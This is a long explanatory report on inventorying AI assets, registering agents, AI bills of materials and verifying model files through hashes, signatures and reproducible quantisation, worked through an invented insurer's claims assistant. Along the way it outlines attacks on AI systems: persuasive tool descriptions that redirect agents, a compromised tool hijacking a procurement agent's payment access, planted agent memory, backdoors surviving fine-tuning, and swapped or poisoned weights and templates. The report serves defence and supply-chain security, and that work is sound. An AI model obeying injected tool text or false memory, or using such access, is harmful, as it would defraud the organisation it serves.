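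Filling in the dependencies also showed that the embedding model has no row yet. It needs one, with an owner and a version like the other assets. If an engineer switched to a newer embedding model without rebuilding the index, searches would return the wrong passages, and the assistant might quote the wrong policy terms.

Rating sensitivity takes some judgement. The base model is public, but the fine-tuned model may have retained passages from claims, so it gets the same rating as the dataset. NIST expects organisations to need new classifications for AI systems, because resources such as training data affect how these systems work and how vulnerable they are. The email tool's code contains no secrets, so its rating reflects what someone could do with the tool.

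The translation API has no hash because the insurer never sees the supplier's files. Its version is whatever label the supplier provides. Entering "None" for the hash is better than leaving the cell empty, which could also mean that nobody has checked.

The inventory should also record which versions belong together. ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore a known good state, meaning a saved version they trust. For the November assistant, that state includes the November model, prompt 31, index 14 and the matching tools. If the insurer restored only an older model, it might pair that model with a prompt written for the newer one.

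### How teams keep an inventory current

Someone could fill in that table by hand in a morning, but keeping it correct is much harder because the insurer retrains its model every month and staff edit the prompt whenever a customer complains.

The most reliable entries come from the pipeline. When training finishes, the pipeline can compute the model's hash, record the versions of the dataset, script and base model, and write the entry before releasing anything. A person still has to choose the owner and the sensitivity, but the pipeline can copy those from the previous version and block the release of a model that lacks them. It will miss anything that bypasses it, such as a prompt that a manager edits through a web page or a model that an engineer copies to a laptop.

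A model registry is a good starting point for a company that already has one, since it can link each model version to the training run that produced it. But registries mainly cover models. The insurer's registry would account for two of the eight rows in the table and wouldn't show copies stored elsewhere.

Scans of source code find AI that developers added without reporting it. A scanner can search for libraries that load models, file types that hold weights and the addresses of AI services. At the insurer, it might find an analyst's script that sends accident reports to a rented model. It can't search code it has no permission to read, and it may miss a program that takes the model's name from a settings file at run time. It will also report a lot of dead code, such as libraries that someone imported but never used.

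Cloud providers let customers list the services, storage and access keys in their accounts, so a nightly script can compare that list with the inventory. The script might find a costly server with a graphics processor, but somebody has to ask what the server is for. The script also can't see inside accounts that departments opened with a company credit card, which are easier to find in expense claims.

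Comparisons between the inventory and running systems should identify both unlisted assets, which may be unprotected, and listed assets that are no longer running. In the second case, someone may have moved the asset without moving its access controls, or nobody may have updated the record. If stale entries pile up, engineers will stop trusting the inventory and stop correcting it.

### Finding AI that nobody recorded

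Some AI use never involves developers. For example, a claims handler might paste letters into a public chatbot. Security teams call unapproved use like this shadow AI, and they usually find it by comparing the internet addresses that company computers contact with a list of known AI services.

NIST suggests dividing network traffic into four groups by source: staff, ordinary automated jobs, the organisation's AI tools, and outside traffic. It acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether outside traffic comes from a person or a bot. Internal traffic is also difficult to sort if an AI tool logs in with a clerk's account, so each tool needs its own account. NIST also sees value in tracking traffic around model registries and dataset sources to detect supply chain attacks. The same traffic can help fill the inventory, because a computer that has just downloaded 15 gigabytes from a model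 hub has probably acquired a model.

Network discovery misses a chatbot on an employee's own phone, and a model that already runs on a laptop without sending network traffic. AI inside approved products is even harder to find. NIST warns that a growing number of existing systems contain AI, and that it isn't always easy to identify, especially in products from other companies. Suppose an update adds a "summarise" button to the insurer's document software. The traffic goes to the same supplier as before, so network discovery shows nothing new. The insurer would have to read the release notes, or require suppliers by contract to announce new AI features.

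Staff know about many of the AI uses that scanners miss, but they may not report them if they expect to be punished. A short amnesty, during which people can register tools without penalty, is cheap and worth trying before buying another scanner.

Comparing two search methods gives a rough idea of how many uses of AI both have missed, which neither method can show alone. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. Suppose a code scan finds 40 uses, network logs show 30, and 20 appear in both. The logs include half of what the scan found. If the two methods are independent, the logs probably include about half of all uses, so the total is around 60. The two methods together found 50, so the insurer should expect about ten more. The real total is likely to be higher, because both methods tend to miss AI inside bought products.

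### What agents add

The claims assistant has two tools, which already makes it a simple agent. ASD's ACSC describes a language-model agent as the model plus its tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. The components other than the model are harder to inventory than a model file because some change, or first appear, while the agent is running.

An inventory entry for a tool should record more than its name and version. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Someone could therefore redirect an agent by rewriting a description, without touching any code, so it makes sense to record a hash of the description as well as of the tool. The entry should also identify the publisher exactly, since attackers may publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones.

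Agents prove who they are with keys or tokens, which attackers can steal more easily if several agents share them or nobody changes them. The inventory should list each long-lived key's owner, purpose and expiry date, but never the key itself. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when a job is complete. Listing thousands of those would be pointless, so the insurer could list the service that issues them and log what it issues.

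An inventory also needs a date for each permission. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Each decision may have looked reasonable at the time, but a dependency graph would have shown that a low-risk tool could provide access to the company's payments.

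Memory is what an agent stores between tasks. The insurer's assistant might note that a certain garage's invoices are reliable. If a fraudster plants a false note like this, the assistant may act on it for months, even though its weights and prompt haven't changed. The inventory entry should record who and what can write to the memory, how long notes last and how to clear them. Because memory changes every few minutes, a hash is of little use except to verify a saved copy.

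Connections made at run time are the hardest to record. Some agents create sub-agents for part of a task, and some tools load new software packages as they work. Many AI applications connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which NSA (2026) describes as a simple, agreed pattern for messages. A user may be able to connect an agent to another database long after the security team has approved the agent's design.

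NSA's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that such agents bring risks that established defences don't adequately address. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the weaknesses listed in the guidance include poor access controls, gaps in how systems manage tokens over their lifetime, and limited audit logging. Limited logging is a serious problem for inventories because a log may be the only record of a connection that lasted two minutes. Even a good log can be incomplete, because tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, as ASD's ACSC points out. The insurer might see that its assistant called the translation API but not what the supplier did with the letter.

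### Registers of agents

The six agencies recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an authorised role. Operators should periodically compare this registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed. They should also keep a registry of third-party components, and restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions that they regularly check.

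Denying unregistered agents access probably does more to keep the registry complete than any scan. When the claims assistant requests a file from the insurer's database, the database checks the assistant's certificate against the registry and refuses the request if there is no entry. An employee who builds an unregistered agent soon finds that it doesn't work, and so has a reason to register it. But this only works if the agent needs access to a system that checks the registry. An agent that only reads public websites and writes to a clerk's screen could run without being registered.

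"Periodically" is also vague for agents that may exist for only ten minutes, because a monthly comparison would miss nearly all of them. Read literally, the rule on unregistered agents also covers sub-agents, so the registry would have to add and remove them automatically. The agencies separately recommend that agents delegate tasks only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted what to whom. That record would let an investigator trace a sub-agent that no longer exists back to its registered parent.

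The guidance doesn't list what a registry entry should contain. NIST (2026) included a document called *Controls for Securing Agentic AI Systems* in slides for a working session in May, which may eventually fill this gap. In the meantime, the insurer could use something like this:

| Field | Claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own certificate, which expires on 31 January 2027 |
| Responsible person | Claims operations manager |
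| Role | Answers claims letters; may not approve payments |
| Permitted tools | Claims lookup 4.2, email 1.9, translation API 2026-09 |
| Permissions | Read claims; send email only to the address on the claim |
| Most sensitive data | Medical reports |
| Memory | Notes on open claims, deleted when the claim closes |
| Sub-agents | Not allowed |
| Last review of permissions | 16 November 2026 |

The row on sensitive data shows that the assistant reads medical reports, which conflicts with the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The insurer may still decide to go ahead, with a clerk approving each reply, but the entry at least lets reviewers see the conflict.

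A large organisation could not keep such a register by hand. According to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, US defence personnel built more than 40,000 custom agents in the first week after they got access to Google's agent-building tool. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had expected a handful. They have since deployed more than half a million agents. At five minutes per entry, registering the first week's agents alone would have taken about 3,300 hours. Google's public sector business sponsored the article, and the figures don't show how many of these agents do anything risky.

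The software that creates agents should automatically add each one to the inventory, along with its tools, permissions and creator. People can then concentrate on reviewing the agents that read confidential data, send messages or change records. An agent that only rewords a clerk's paragraphs hardly needs a review, as long as the inventory is updated if someone later gives it access to email.

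## What does a bill of materials for AI record?

To inventory the libraries inside a purchased product, or the training data of its base model, the insurer depends on records from suppliers. An SBOM for AI puts these records in a standard form that other companies' software can read. The closest thing to an agreed list of what it should contain is the set of minimum elements that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026.

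### How the AI list extends the general one

An SBOM for AI starts from the SBOM for ordinary software. On 29 July 2026 CISA and its partners replaced the US government's 2021 list of minimum elements with one that has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight record each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies.

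CISA applies this list to AI software but adds no elements specific to AI, and it lets authors leave out files that aren't code. Under a literal reading, the insurer could list every library in its claims assistant, omit the weights and the training letters, and still meet the standard.

The G7 list covers both weights and training data. The 2025 concept paper from BSI and its partners had suggested rough groups of elements, called clusters. Experts from the G7 agencies then worked on the details from August 2025 to February 2026, adding some clusters and removing others. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the result as a guide to what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI, one that will probably change as the technology does. These voluntary elements supplement the general SBOM elements.

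| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature, tool and date of the SBOM |
| System level properties | 9 | Components, data flow, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash, training properties, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, hash |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, vulnerability references |
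| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness scores, uptime |

All 17 of CISA's fields have a counterpart among these 50 elements, often in nearly the same words. The borrowed wording is sometimes awkward. For example, the G7 definition of a model's hash refers to an "executable component artifact", although a safetensors file isn't executable. The accompanying example makes clear that a hash of the weights counts.

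The two lists define dependencies differently. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A fully fine-tuned model runs without the original base model, so under that definition the insurer wouldn't have to mention the base model. The G7 group also counts cases where one component is "largely derived" from another, so its definition would cover the base model.

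### The elements that matter most for security

An identifier is a key that a program can look up in a database. Names are a poor substitute because several models may have the same name, and people shorten names. If a hub withdraws a malicious model, the insurer can search all its SBOMs for the model's identifier within seconds. Searching by hash also finds renamed copies, but converting the file to another format changes its hash. Recording both the identifier and the hash covers more cases than recording either alone.

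Lineage shows which earlier models a model comes from. A backdoor in a base model can survive fine-tuning, so the insurer needs lineage to learn that a fault in someone else's model may also be in its own. The G7 group places lineage in its "model description" element, alongside capabilities and known limitations. If suppliers write that description as a paragraph, software can't search it reliably. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, give lineage its own field, which seems better, and call it critical for tracing newly identified risks. Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs before joining the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

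An investigator who suspects poisoning would start with dataset provenance, which includes how any synthetic data was created. None of the ten dataset elements is a version or a date, though Friedman and Leiserson treat these as basic. The insurer builds a new dataset every month, so it would have to put the month in the name or the identifier.

Data flow, part of the system cluster, covers the links between components, including the interfaces of outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate. For the claims assistant, it would show that letters go to a translation company. A firm considering the assistant might never learn this from a list of components, and may care about it more than about any library.

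The vulnerabilities element is a link to a database of known flaws, such as the supplier's own security page. A link is sensible because a list in the file would be out of date as soon as someone found another flaw.

The list has no element specifically for the system prompt, although the insurer could enter it as a system component. It also has no element for how much a system decides on its own. The G7 group considered one and recognised that it would help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. Two insurers could therefore produce nearly identical files even if a clerk approves every email at one and nobody does at the other. The group allows additional elements, so an insurer with an agent should add one for autonomy.

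### Sample entries for the claims assistant

Suppose a partner firm wants to use the insurer's assistant and asks for an SBOM. The table shows some of the entries for the base model, its original training data and the fine-tuning dataset. The names are invented, and the hashes are shortened as before.

| Component | Element | Entry | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Identifier | pkg:huggingface/harbour/harbour-8b@5d20 | Insurer |
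| Base model | Version | 2.1 | Insurer |
| Base model | Hash and algorithm | 7c1e, SHA-256 | Insurer |
| Base model | Lineage | No earlier model, according to the model card | Only the supplier |
| Base model | Training properties | Pre-training, then instruction tuning, according to the model card | Only the supplier |
| Original training data | Provenance | Unknown | Only the supplier |
| Original training data | Hash | Unknown | Only the supplier |
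| Fine-tuning dataset | Identifier | claims-letters-2026-11 | Insurer |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Hash | b40d | Insurer |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Provenance | Claims archive; an outside API translated the foreign letters | Insurer |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Sensitivity | Personal data, including medical reports | Insurer |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Dependencies | Cleaning script 12, translation API 2026-09 | Insurer, except for the model behind the API |

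The insurer can compute the base model's hash from the file it downloaded, but it can only repeat the model card's information about lineage and training. It should name the card as the source of that information, because otherwise the partner may assume that the insurer checked it.

CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether they don't know missing information or are withholding it. The insurer writes "unknown" for the original training data. If the base model's maker wrote its own SBOM, it would have to write "withheld", since it presumably knows what it trained on. The partner can then see where asking again might help. CISA also wants authors to give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information, and says recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

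### The two file formats

The G7 list doesn't specify a file format for this information. CycloneDX and SPDX are the dominant formats in practice, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that software can process. The insurer therefore needs tools that read both. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, by Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), reports that companies often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

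Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of OWASP's CycloneDX, which can describe hardware, services and vulnerabilities as well as software and models. According to CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, a model is a component with the type "machine-learning-model". Its identifier should include the exact revision on the hub, since many models have no conventional version number. Datasets can appear as short descriptions inside the model's entry or as separate components. Separate components suit the insurer better because several models can refer to the same dataset.

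A shortened CycloneDX file for the insurer's fine-tuned model might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "claims-model",
      "version": "2026-11",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e92a..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
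          "name": "harbour-8b",
          "version": "2.1",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/harbour/harbour-8b@5d20"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "claims-letters-2026-11" }]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "claims-letters-2026-11",
    "name": "Claims letters, November 2026"
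  }]
}
```

The "pedigree" part records lineage in a form that software can follow from the claims model to the base model and any earlier ones, so CycloneDX handles lineage better than the G7 list does. The format is weaker on training. Its field for the learning approach takes one of five values, while a large language model usually goes through several kinds of training. The guide's own example lists the approach for Qwen-7B as "supervised", but the guide also describes the model as pre-trained on web text, books and code, which better fits its definition of "self-supervised" learning. A separate CycloneDX vocabulary partly makes up for this by naming common tuning methods. The guide acknowledges that the model card section follows an early Google toolkit and promises significant improvements.

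Version 3.0 of the Linux Foundation's SPDX, released in April 2024, consists of profiles that each cover one subject. A working group of more than 90 participants considered 103 candidate fields for AI. Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom helped write the specification, report that the group chose 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets. The AI profile covers a model's architecture, training and risks, and the dataset profile covers sources, preprocessing, biases and sensitive data. Relationships between entries can link, for example, a model to its training data.

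SPDX requires only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields, because the group wanted fields that most projects could fill in. This makes SPDX easier to adopt, but a file can pass every format check and still lack most of the G7 elements. The same is true of CycloneDX, where even the model card is recommended rather than required.

SPDX 3.0 also has no profile for hardware or outside services, so it has no dedicated place for some of the G7's system and infrastructure elements. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a release candidate that adds profiles for both, and one for operations. Bennet also lists AI agents as a topic for the next version. The SPDX project warns that features of the candidate may change or disappear before the final release.

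Other G7 elements fit neither format well. A supplier could record its incident resolution time as a custom property, but the buyer's software couldn't interpret it. Either format can also hold a sentence about a security control such as "input filters", but suppliers have no shared vocabulary for describing these controls. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Friedman suggests mapping the G7 guidance to what companies already use as a next step. Until someone does, each supplier has to decide where to record each element, and even careful suppliers may choose differently.

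### Generating the file after release

Anyone can generate an SBOM for a public model from its page on a hub. The 2026 paper *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* used an OWASP generator that works this way. The user enters a model's name or address, and the tool collects the public metadata, model card, licence, configuration and any links, and writes them to a CycloneDX file.

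The insurer could do this for its base model in a minute, without the publisher's help. But the tool can only collect what the publisher wrote, and publishers leave a lot out. It also can't check the publisher's claims, a criticism that *AIBoMGen*, by Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), makes of ALOHA, a similar generator. ALOHA assumes that the uploaded model came from the training process described on the page, so it can't detect that someone swapped the file or processed the data in a way the page doesn't mention.

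Some tools also read the model file. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, which extracts metadata from PyTorch, ONNX and safetensors files and from Python projects. The file is better evidence of the model's format and structure than the page is, because the file is what the insurer will run. It normally contains little information about the training data.

### Generating the file during training

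A team that trains or fine-tunes a model can record much more. AIGen, a tool by Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), takes settings, scores and version numbers from MLflow, a widely used program that logs training runs. It can also collect information from GitHub, Hugging Face and the data-sharing site Kaggle. For each SPDX field, AIGen checks a ranked list of sources until it finds a value.

A language model uses the training code and documentation to draft the fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations. It can run on the team's own computers, so the insurer wouldn't have to send its code to anyone. Finally, AIGen checks the file against the SPDX rules and reports missing fields for a person to fill in, without stopping the pipeline.

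Pepe and colleagues tried AIGen on eight open-source projects, after adding MLflow logging to each. They rated 59% of the 124 generated fields as perfect and another 32% as good, with only minor omissions. Fields that came straight from logs were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details or had trouble following long files, and a model's limitations often depended on facts outside the code.

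These ratings come from the tool's developers and cover only eight projects. The difference between logged and drafted fields is still convincing, because copying a number is much easier than judging what a model can't do. The insurer should have someone review the drafted fields before sending the file out. An invented limitation is worse than a blank field, since the partner firm will read it as the insurer's own statement.

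AIGen depends on the logs, so if the training script logs the wrong dataset, the SBOM will contain the same error. AIBoMGen avoids this by running the training itself. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting CycloneDX file. Vandendriessche and colleagues found that this added 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Their jobs were small, and hashing a very large dataset would take longer.

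To keep the record reliable, AIBoMGen doesn't let the developer use custom training scripts, which could falsify it. The prototype supports only certain classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, so the insurer couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. AIBoMGen also doesn't assess the quality or purpose of the data, so if the forged letters were in the archive, it would record them accurately and train on them.

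Recipients need to know which method an author used, so the "generation context" element records it with values such as "before build" and "after build". Those terms come from ordinary software and fit training loosely, but authors may use more specific ones. The insurer could write "during fine-tuning" for its own model and "from hub page" for the base model, so that the partner would know which entries to trust more.

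### Objections and replies

Some critics consider the G7 list too long to be a minimum. Friedman and Leiserson argue that optional elements can't serve as a minimum, and that some elements, such as security controls, are too open-ended for companies to apply consistently. But Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats works on SBOMs, told CyberScoop that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and finally provides a clear baseline.

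The critics have the better argument, mainly because the list has no priorities. The G7 group calls all the clusters apart from metadata equally important, which puts a system's uptime on the same level as a model's hash. A small supplier with little time gets no help in deciding what to record first. Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with names, versions, hashes, licences and direct suppliers, and leaving the finer details of data provenance until people agree on how to describe them. That would make it much easier to find a bad component, but it would do less to help a buyer judge an unfamiliar one, because the postponed details include where the data originally came from and how people processed it.

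Another objection is the effort required. Daniel Bardenstein, the head of the software security company Manifest Cyber, welcomed the guidance but told CyberScoop that he worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both he and Raidman have built generators for these files, so they have an interest in demand for them. The usual reply is automation, which works well for hashes, versions and settings but poorly for descriptions, as the AIGen results show. The insurer can limit the work by writing the descriptions once and reusing them each month, with a person reviewing them only when the data sources or the base model change.

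Friedman and Leiserson add that a vague standard can leave suppliers unsure what buyers will ask for, so they may do nothing or collect data that has little use in managing risk. If every customer wants a different file, the supplier has to prepare the same facts several times.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because many of the largest commercial developers keep their training data and lineage secret. The entries that matter most for security will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the fields should stay on the list and be openly marked as missing, because visible gaps may gradually shift expectations. They also suggest that buyers ask for less than full disclosure. For example, a European company could ask a supplier to certify that it collected its data under privacy rules, or have an outside assessor confirm this, without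 seeing the list of sources.

Another of their proposals is to require suppliers to keep the records internally and answer specific questions, such as whether a product contains a certain dataset. This protects secrets, but the buyer has to trust that the records exist and the answers are correct. Friedman and Leiserson accept it as a first step but want buyers to receive the file eventually, so that they don't have to question every supplier whenever a new threat appears.

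Secrecy also justifies fewer omissions than suppliers may claim. A version number and a hash reveal nothing about how a company trained its model, so a supplier that offers downloadable weights has no good reason to leave out either, even if it withholds details about its data.

The last objection is that the files become outdated. CISA expects a new SBOM with every release, and a pipeline can generate it automatically. For cloud services that change many times a day, CISA says that so many files could overwhelm both those who produce them and those who receive them, and it mentions snapshots through an API as one option. The insurer's pipeline should produce a new file when prompts change as well as after each monthly retraining.

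Producing the files more often doesn't record what happens while a system runs. Raidman criticised the G7 guidance for not dealing with this adequately. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge the same limit in their proposal, which can't capture agents that come and go between two releases. They argue that methods for tracking such behaviour are too new to impose on everyone. This is a fair reason to keep run-time behaviour out of the SBOM, provided that nobody mistakes the file for a full account of the system. The insurer still needs its agent register and logs to track that behaviour.

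The G7 group says that an SBOM for AI isn't sufficient on its own, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. If the insurer files its base model's SBOM in a folder and a researcher reports a flaw in that model the next day, the SBOM won't help until someone opens it. A program that compares the SBOM's identifiers with new advisories every night could warn the insurer by morning, but only if somebody publishes an advisory for the model and uses the same identifier.

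## How can a recorded model be checked against the file that runs?

An SBOM can describe the insurer's model accurately while the server runs a different file. An engineer may have loaded last month's version, or an intruder may have swapped the weights. The table lists four kinds of check that can detect this, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass proves | Whom the user has to trust |
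|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files match a recorded value | Whoever supplied the value |
| Signature | A particular key holder vouched for these exact files | The key holder, and whoever links the key to a name |
| Attestation about training | A training service recorded these inputs and this output | The operator of the service |
| Hardware-backed attestation | Known code turned these inputs into this output inside a protected processor | The processor's maker, and whoever reviewed the code |

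### Comparing hashes

The insurer's pipeline already records a hash of each new model in the inventory. Before loading the model, the server computes the hash again and compares the two values. SHA-256, a common algorithm for this, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 value.

A large model is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it holds settings, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model reads, and often a template that arranges the system prompt and messages. A manifest lists every file with its hash:

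```
chat_template.txt             3d90...
config.json                   a1f7...
tokenizer.json                6be2...
weights-1-of-2.safetensors    c854...
weights-2-of-2.safetensors    19dd...
```

A hash of the manifest then covers the whole folder, so the value 7c1e in the insurer's inventory could be that hash. The checking program has to look for missing and extra files as well as altered ones. Otherwise someone could add a malicious file to the folder, and every file in the manifest would still match.

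The European Standard requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, but a hash offers little protection if it is stored beside the file. An intruder who takes over the base model publisher's account can upload poisoned weights and replace the old hash with a matching one, and the insurer's check will still pass. An SBOM has the same weakness. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) store the model's SHA-256 value in the bill of materials and warn that attackers can forge such records if nobody signs them.

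The insurer should therefore keep its own copy of the expected hash, away from the hub. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes this for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. KServe normally downloads a model from a storage address at startup and runs whatever is there. Under the proposal, which KServe's developers are still reviewing, an operator writes the expected hash into the deployment settings, and the model doesn't start if the downloaded file's hash is different. This would catch any change since the insurer's first download, but not a model that was already bad by then.

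The check adds almost no time if the server computes the hash while the file arrives. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 GB of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, which took 37 minutes to download. Hashing during the download changed the total time by less than 0.1%, while reading the whole file again afterwards to hash it added 53.4%. At 14 GB, close to the size of the insurer's base model, the second reading added 7%. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, so the processor had spare capacity. On much faster storage, hashing could become the bottleneck. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system for authenticating models and datasets, concentrates on the hash calculation because the files are so large.

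A file can also change after the check. In Kliukovkin's design, the server checks the model once at startup and then keeps it in storage that neighbouring programs may be able to reach. If the model server crashes and restarts, it may reload the file without a new check. Giving the server read-only access to the file reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because another program could still have permission to write to that storage.

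### Signing the manifest

With a signature, the insurer no longer needs a separate trusted hash for each new version of a model. The publisher builds the manifest and signs it with a private key. The insurer recomputes the file hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. An intruder on the model hub can replace every file on the page but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

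The main standard for this comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that sits beside the model and covers the weights, settings, tokenizer and, optionally, datasets. The standard works with any model format, and publishers don't have to repackage the model. A dataset is also a folder of files, so the insurer could sign its November letters the same way.

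A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but treats templates and settings as text anyone may edit later. Signing the whole release and checking it before use stops the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so. For the same reason, the insurer should include the system prompt in its own signed release.

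The insurer also has to know that a public key belongs to the publisher. NVIDIA, for example, signs models in its NGC Catalog. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, from NVIDIA, describes how users download the model, the signature and then the certificate with the public key, all from NGC. A user who downloads the certificate again for each check depends on NGC being secure, much like a user who relies on a hash stored beside the file. It is safer to save the certificate once, confirm it through another channel, and use the saved copy from then on.

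Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the following procedure for every training pipeline:

1. The pipeline logs in to an identity provider, which confirms that it is, for example, the publisher's official release account.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
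3. The pipeline signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The publisher releases the model with the certificate and proof of the log entry.

The insurer can check the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Nobody has to guard a private key for years, but the user has to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, doesn't consider the central log a major problem, because independent monitors watch it. Josefsson's larger complaint is that the developers of newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing public keys.

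The log makes it possible to detect when a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, though Sigstore presents it as a way to stop such releases. Someone with a stolen login can still sign a model, and the publisher will only find out if it watches the log for entries under its own name.

The person who verifies a model also has to specify whose signature to expect. Anyone, including an attacker, can get a valid signature from Sigstore, so the insurer's script must reject every identity except the publisher's. It should also check the model's name and version because, as Kliukovkin points out, an attacker who controls the storage could supply an older model that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. The script must also block any model without a signature, because an attacker can easily delete the signature file.

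### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Google tried automatic signing with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle's prototype signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site, so authors had no extra steps.

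These examples show that signing works at the scale of a large catalogue, but the three companies all helped to develop the OpenSSF standard, and there seems to be no published count of how many public models carry a signature. Kliukovkin found in 2026 that producers had begun to sign models but that checking signatures when a model is served "remains manual". An add-on for Kubernetes, software for managing server clusters, can check a model's signature before the model starts, but only if an operator has set it up.

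Signing during upload is convenient but proves less than signing during training. If someone tampers with the insurer's model after training but before upload, Kaggle's method would sign the altered file. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend signing during training and checking the signature when the model reaches a hub, when a team deploys it, and when someone uses it to build another model. Google (2025) adds, in a post on its security blog, that this approach protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

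### When the running file isn't the signed one

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the original. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, typically about four instead of 16, which would shrink the insurer's base model from roughly 16 GB to 5 GB. This changes every byte of the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy, often someone with no connection to the publisher, can sign the new file, but that signature only shows who made it and would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

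In principle, anyone could check the copy by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised copies. None recorded everything needed to repeat the process with certainty. For 148, the original weights and calibration data were obtainable in principle, and only a record of the software environment was missing. GGUF has no field for this, so the result reflects the format more than carelessness by publishers.

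Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four well-documented repositories. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one exactly. The cards didn't state which parts of the model the publisher had stored at higher precision or how the quantisation program had been compiled. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. This tiny difference can lead the program to choose another scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. After Liu and Tsai supplied both missing details, seven of the eight files matched on an ordinary x86 processor.

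One compiler setting removed the rounding differences between the two kinds of computer the researchers compared most closely, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. They also tested whether a verifier could tolerate small differences. Normal variation was large enough to hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit, so only an exact match is reliable.

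The insurer can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantising it itself. It should record the program's version, the compiler settings and the hash of any calibration file, then sign the result. It also has to save the calibration file, which can't be recreated reliably. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

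### Attestations about training

Fine-tuning also breaks the link to the original signature, and repeating it as a check is much less practical than repeating quantisation. Training takes longer, and small rounding differences can build up over thousands of steps. A partner can instead ask for a signed statement of how the insurer fine-tuned the model.

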